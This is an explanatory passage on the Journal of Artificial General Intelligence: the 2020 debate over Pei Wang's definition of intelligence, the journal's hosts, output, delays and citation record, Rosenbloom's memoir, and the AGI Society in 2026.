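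Wang also used the definition to argue against the idea of superintelligence. He reasoned that if intelligence is a set of problems a machine can solve, machines will sooner or later solve more than people can. But if it is a set of principles, anyone who builds an intelligent machine must understand them, so the machine will remain comprehensible. The second half of this argument is weak, because a person can understand the principles by which a system learns without knowing what it will have learned after years of experience. Wang himself emphasized that experience would determine most of what NARS could do.

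### A survey and 110 invitations

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis had already surveyed opinion on definitions of intelligence, and 58.6% of their 567 respondents agreed with Wang's. By Wang's own distinction, such a survey can show how people use a word but not which definition would make the best research goal. The result is evidence that his definition is similar to common usage, but it is little help in judging the definition by the other three standards. Respondents who agreed with Wang's definition could also have agreed with a rival one.

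Monett, Lewis and Thórisson edited the commentary issue, *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). It is dated February 2020, runs to 100 pages and went online on 3 March. The editors invited 110 people, of whom 20 accepted, 42 declined and 48 did not reply. None of the 35 women they invited accepted. If everyone invited had been equally likely to accept, the chance of this would have been roughly one in five thousand, so it was probably not just luck, though the numbers alone don't show why it happened. John Fox was one of the commentators, but the bibliography site Researchr wrongly lists John F. Sowa instead.

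The contributors ranged from AGI regulars to prominent figures in mainstream AI. Thórisson, who was both an editor and a commentator, was the warmest. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he called Wang's definition the most important anyone had proposed, because it singled out the ability to work things out when existing knowledge runs short. But he wanted to qualify "adaptation", a word people also use of evolution, and even of sand that takes the shape of a bucket. He argued that an intelligent agent can accept or invent arbitrary constraints, such as washing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Wang had already ruled out evolution by confining adaptation to a single lifetime, so Thórisson's new point was the emphasis on freely chosen constraints.

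### The objections

Several commentators thought that results should matter more than Wang allowed. Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was already committed to the rival definition he had written with Hutter. They had considered including resource limits in it but rejected the idea as "either superfluous, or wrong", arguing that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang replied in the target article that every intelligence test he knew of had a time limit, and that few people would call it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

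Ordinary intuition supports Wang in one case and Legg and Hutter in another. A student who finishes an exam in half the time seems cleverer, as Wang would expect. But a machine with enough knowledge and computing power for every task it would ever meet would score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure. By Wang's definition it would not be intelligent at all, which many people would find hard to accept. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, also wanted success at tasks to count for more. Wang had deliberately left success out of the definition because a sensible adjustment can fail through no fault of the system that made it.

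In *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence*, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2020) preferred McCarthy's older definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Sutton added that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. A householder finds it useful to think of a thermostat as trying to keep a room warm, while a repairer thinks about its wiring. On this view, a system achieves goals if people understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism.

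This makes intelligence a matter of degree, with even very simple devices having some. Wang had argued against any definition broad enough to count conventional computers as even slightly intelligent, because it would give researchers no new direction. A thermostat that always responds in the same way would fit what he called instinct. The two disagree partly about what a definition is for. Sutton's test helps an observer decide how to describe a system, while Wang wanted instructions for building one.

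François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, was closer to Wang on the main point. In *On the measure of intelligence*, Chollet (2019) also distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he treated as efficiency in acquiring new skills. But he wanted to measure intelligence, and his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is meant to make comparisons fair by relying only on knowledge close to what people are born with. Wang agreed that intelligence comes in degrees but doubted that a fixed set of problems could test it. A good score on an IQ test suggests that a person learns well, because people start with similar abilities, but a computer's designers can prepare it for the test alone. Chollet's benchmark addresses this weakness, and Wang offered no measure of his own.

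In a related paper, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy objected to taking people as the model of general intelligence. He argued that humans are not general intelligences, so human-level AI and AGI are different things. This objection has less force against Wang's definition than it may seem, because Wang never took generality to mean solving everything, though he treated the human mind as the most typical example of intelligence and rejected any definition that an average person would fail. He points to a 2007 statement, written with Goertzel, that a general system has the potential to solve any problem if it gets the right experience. Yampolskiy could still ask whether people have even that potential.

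Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin made the broadest challenge, doubting that the field needed to choose one definition. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) accepted Wang's definition as one of many but objected to using any narrow definition to decide what counts as AI. He favoured a "big tent" and saw no need for a separate term such as AGI. He also argued that Wang's definition falls short of exactness, one of Wang's own standards, because "adapt to its environment" means little without the two and a half pages that explain it. This also casts some doubt on the survey, since people who agreed with the short version may have understood it differently.

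Wang had already conceded that no working definition is simply correct and that researchers may use the name as they like, but he did not accept that their projects share a goal. Stone's preferred definition describes AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act. In Wang's terms, this is closer to a dictionary definition, which can cover the whole field because it does not specify what to build. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that Wang had defined only intelligence, not AI as a research area.

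The two also disagreed about how a definition would affect regulation. Wang thought that regulators needed to distinguish systems whose behaviour their designers fix in advance from systems that acquire most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, after they start running. Stone thought that a single definition would mislead policymakers and that they should regulate particular technologies sector by sector.

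Wang's response to the commentaries appeared in the same issue, followed by pieces from Roger Schank, Aaron Sloman and Alan Winfield. The editors reported that no consensus had emerged. In the February 2026 update of his overview, Wang still said the field lacked an agreed definition, and called claims that someone had achieved AGI "only personal opinions".

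## Publishing record and standing among AI venues, to 2026

The commentaries on Wang's definition filled JAGI's second issue of 2020. The AGI Society still says the journal publishes two issues a year, but JAGI published at most one a year from 2021 to 2025.

### Hosts and dates

The journal was first published on the website of the AGI Network, which is named in the copyright notice of Hutter's 2009 article. The Australian National University keeps a copy of that article and in August 2015 recorded its publisher as De Gruyter Open, the open-access arm of the Berlin publisher De Gruyter. De Gruyter Open later took the name Sciendo. By November 2025, when volume 15 came out, the journal was on Reference Global, a platform that works with Paradigm Publishing Services. The AGI Society publishes the journal there, with Paradigm as its partner.

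The early papers have misleading dates on the current site. Hutter (2009), Wang's opening editorial, and the editorial to the December 2010 issue by Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2011) all have an online date of 23 November 2011, most likely because the publisher loaded all the back issues at once. The papers' permanent identifiers (DOIs) support this, because their serial numbers form a single run. Hutter's article, the second item in the first issue, has the number 2. *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgasson, 2012) has the number 15, and dblp lists exactly 14 items before it. The identifiers also share the digits "011", which probably stand for 2011. The year of the issue is the right one to cite for these papers.

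The journal's article identifiers from 2025 begin with the same publisher's prefix as those from 2011. The journal therefore probably left the AGI Network with the upload, and its later changes of host may have taken place within one publishing business. The journal has always been free to read. Thórisson and Helgasson's review appeared under a licence that allows any reuse with credit, but since Goertzel's survey in 2014 the journal has also used a stricter licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions.

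### Output

The table counts articles without editorials. It treats the two sets of commentaries separately and leaves the articles of 2018 and 2026 uncounted.

| Year | Volume | Issues | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2010 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2011 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 3 | 3 | 7, plus commentaries |
| 2013 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 2014 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2015 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2016 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
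| 2017 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | 9 | 1 | not counted |
| 2019 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020 | 11 | 2 | 3, plus commentaries |
| 2021 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 2022 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 16 | 1 | not counted |

The journal published 22 issues in the 17 calendar years to 2025. It reached its stated frequency in only five of those years, and its own list of volumes has nothing for 2024. Much of the early output came from special issues. Six of the seven articles in 2010, for example, were from an issue on comparing computer models of human thinking, built around a challenge in which the models had to control a changing system. Some later volumes are long despite having few articles. The two articles from 2016 fill 127 pages, 103 of them on a single cognitive architecture, Sigma.

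Issue dates are a poor guide to when articles appeared. The only article in the December 2017 issue, on an agent that keeps its internal condition stable, went online in March 2018. Volume 12 is dated January 2021, but its articles were still appearing that November. The journal evidently opens an issue and adds articles as they become ready. The listing for the newest issue, *Volume 16 (2026): Issue 1 (May 2026)*, names no articles, and given past practice, the issue may not have been complete in May.

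### Delays

The journal could once publish papers quickly. Thórisson and Helgasson submitted their review on 17 February 2012, the editor accepted it 84 days later, and it was online ten days after that. The journal accepted Goertzel's survey in March 2014 but did not publish it until 30 December.

*In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025), a memoir that makes up nearly all of volume 15, is the journal's slowest publication on record. The journal received it on 27 August 2022, accepted it almost 17 months later, on 22 January 2024, and published it after another 22 months, in November 2025. For comparison, AI Perspectives, a journal that Thórisson edits, had a median of 141 days from submission to acceptance in 2023. The memoir's length may explain some of the reviewing time, but it cannot easily explain the delay between acceptance and publication.

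The accompanying editorial suggests that the finished memoir may have been delayed because it was waiting for an issue to appear in. In that editorial, *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures*, Lebiere (2025) introduced the memoir as a special issue. The journal received the editorial on 20 November 2025, accepted it the next day and published it on 26 November. A three-year delay matters less for a memoir than for an experiment on current AI systems, which other researchers would probably have overtaken by then.

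### Articles from 2020 to 2025

Between 2020 and 2025, large learned models came to dominate AI, but none of the journal's article titles from those years mentions language models. Several of the articles are about reinforcement learning, and one argues that its usual form would not lead to AGI.

Samuel Allen Alexander argued in *The Archimedean trap* (2020) that a general intelligence should be able to take on some tasks that cannot be represented accurately with real-number rewards. Real numbers are the ordinary numbers used for measuring. However small one positive real number is and however large another, adding the small one to itself enough times produces a total bigger than the large one. Traditional reinforcement learning uses real numbers as rewards, so enough small rewards always outweigh a large one. But in some tasks, one kind of success matters more than any amount of another.

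Suppose a rescue robot's designers want finding a survivor to matter more than any saving in battery life. They award 1,000 points for a survivor and one point for each minute of battery saved. The robot will then score higher if it leaves somebody behind to save 1,001 minutes. Awarding a million points for a survivor only raises the number of minutes it would have to save.

One reply is that real machines have limits. If the robot can never save more than 10,000 minutes, then giving it 10,001 points per survivor will always put survivors first. Alexander's supporters could answer that a general-purpose system will meet tasks whose limits nobody knows in advance. A better reply is that an agent's training signal need not have the same structure as everything the agent learns. A system trained on ordinary numbers might still learn to understand and follow the rule that survivors come first.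 Alexander's argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about reducing such priorities to a single score, but it is weaker as a prediction that reinforcement learning will fail. Designers could also use a richer number system, or have the agent learn from comparisons between outcomes.

Alexander and three co-authors returned to reinforcement learning in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other circumstances. To do well in many of these, an agent has to take its own behaviour into account, so its average score could measure self-reflection. Hibbard's 2012 proof about agents keeping their goals had assumed that the environment could not read the agent's program, an assumption these environments drop.

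The journal was also still publishing sequels to its earliest work. One of the four articles that dblp lists in Volume 12 was the second part of Hutter's 2009 paper. Another, by Alexander and Hibbard, offered variations on an intelligence measure that Hibbard had proposed.

In 2023 JAGI published Shreya Rajagopal's *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, a response to a debate in mainstream AI. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton had proposed in 2021 that an agent maximizing reward in a rich enough environment could develop most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. Their paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the large AI journals, and its position is close to the opposite of Alexander's. Rajagopal took the proposal as a starting point and looked to animal learning for ideas about how to build such an agent.

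### Rosenbloom's memoir

Rosenbloom had worked on cognitive architectures since the 1970s. He began the memoir when he was close to retirement and had cancer, and modelled it partly on the "last lecture", a talk in which an academic passes on what matters most. He also uses it to defend his approach to research, describing himself as an explorer who is more interested in finding new ways of looking at the mind than in proving theorems or running experiments.

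Rosenbloom's method looks for a fixed structure that supports many behaviours, which he summarizes as "system = architecture + variations". For example, he and his colleagues turned a regularity in how people improve with practice into a learning mechanism called chunking, in which a system stores the result of solving a problem so that it can reuse it later. Chunking became part of Soar, the architecture he developed with Allen Newell and John Laird. Rosenbloom also reports that he spent years trying to add a version of chunking to Sigma, his later architecture, and never found a satisfactory way to do it.

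Rosenbloom arranges his career in four tiers. The first contains particular architectures such as Soar and Sigma. The second is the Common Model of Cognition, an attempt to state what researchers agree on about humanlike minds. The third maps the technologies behind AI and cognitive science, and the fourth covers computing as a whole. In his editorial, Lebiere praises Rosenbloom for being willing to give up a particular solution at a time when people "too often believe in silver bullet solutions", though he does not name those solutions.

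### Citations and comparison with larger venues

By May 2026, Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers and counts citations between them, had recorded 531 citations of Wang's 2019 article defining AI. That is almost 80 a year, a large number for an article in a small journal. Researchers may cite the article simply because they need a definition of AI, so the count does not show how many adopted Wang's. Eckersley and Sandberg's article on brain emulation had eight citations in April 2026, 12 years after publication. Because the counts differ so much, an average per article would mostly reflect one or two papers.

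The impact factor, the usual measure of a journal's standing, is also unreliable for JAGI because the journal publishes so few articles. It is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles, normally those from the previous two years, receive in a year. An impact factor for 2025 would cover 2023 and 2024, when JAGI published only two articles. A single widely cited paper could give the journal a high impact factor that collapsed the following year. The journal's home page lists no impact factor.

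The journal gives a rejection rate of more than 30%. The true rate could be much higher, but this figure is not evidence that the journal is very selective. At exactly 30%, publishing two articles a year would require only about three submissions. Goertzel credited Wang with putting quality ahead of quantity, which may explain some of the low output, but a shortage of submissions is at least as likely an explanation.

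The journal *Artificial Intelligence* is much larger than JAGI. A list for its prize for prominent papers, AIJ (2013), contains 366 papers from 2008 to 2013, or about 61 a year. JAGI published 27 articles between 2009 and 2013, its most productive period. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), running since 1993, is more like JAGI in that it is also free to read and has a nonprofit publisher. Open access alone therefore gives an author little reason to prefer JAGI over JAIR. JAIR's *Vol. 85 (2026)* (2026) opened in January, and by September JAIR (2026) had reached volume 87.

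Most AGI research in the Society's own circle now appears in the conference proceedings. dblp's *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists two Springer volumes for the 2025 meeting alone. Safety researchers mostly publish at the large machine-learning conferences, in preprints and on the websites of AI companies and research groups. These outlets publish much faster than JAGI has recently, and they reach the people who build and test current systems.

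### Editors as authors

Wang, the editor-in-chief, wrote three of the 52 articles counted in the table, as well as the response to the 2020 commentaries. Hutter wrote two, Goertzel one, and Thórisson one with a colleague. All four are directors of the AGI Society. Together they contributed to at least seven articles, including two of the three in the first issue and both of the journal's long attempts to define AGI.

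Such overlap is common in a small field, and it does less harm if someone else handles the paper. Włodzisław Duch, for example, edited Thórisson and Helgasson's review and collected outside responses to it with Ah-Hwee Tan and Stan Franklin. *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012) published those responses beside the review. Readers could see both the article and criticism of it, as they could with Wang's definition in 2020.

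Rosenbloom's memoir had an editor with closer ties to its author. Lebiere, who handled it and wrote the admiring editorial, had created the Common Model of Cognition with Rosenbloom and Laird. A memoir contains few claims that need independent checking, but this was the only article the journal published in two years.

### Room for other approaches

The best defence of JAGI is that it gives researchers somewhere to publish work that does not follow the dominant method. Wang's objection to equating "AGI" with "language model" is part of that defence. If language models turn out to lack something important, work on reasoning systems, cognitive architectures or animal learning may help to supply it, and a journal that followed current results closely might have rejected that work. JAGI's aims do not exclude language models, so their absence from its paper titles could reflect what authors submitted.

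The journal published eight articles from 2021 to 2025, too few to sustain an alternative research programme. The two volumes of conference papers from 2025 suggest that researchers still produce plenty of work on general intelligence but send most of it elsewhere.

### The AGI Society in 2026

The AGI Society writes that AGI was "once a fringe idea" but is now widely recognized as the defining goal of the field. The founders described their position very differently. The Society still gives their reason for a separate name, but in the past tense.

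The AGI Society states its mission as "Navigate society through the transition to AGI." It works through local chapters, the conference and JAGI, which it describes as a "peer-reviewed scholarly record" that makes knowledge durable.

The AGI Society publicizes its conference more than the journal. AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* reports that more than 500 people attend each year, in person and online, and lists Rosenbloom among the names advertised for 2026. The brochure for that meeting, *The 19th Annual World Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (AGI Society, 2026), introduces the Society and its conferences without mentioning the journal. The Society's appeal for donations mentions the journal but gives its name incorrectly as the "Journal of Artificial General Research".
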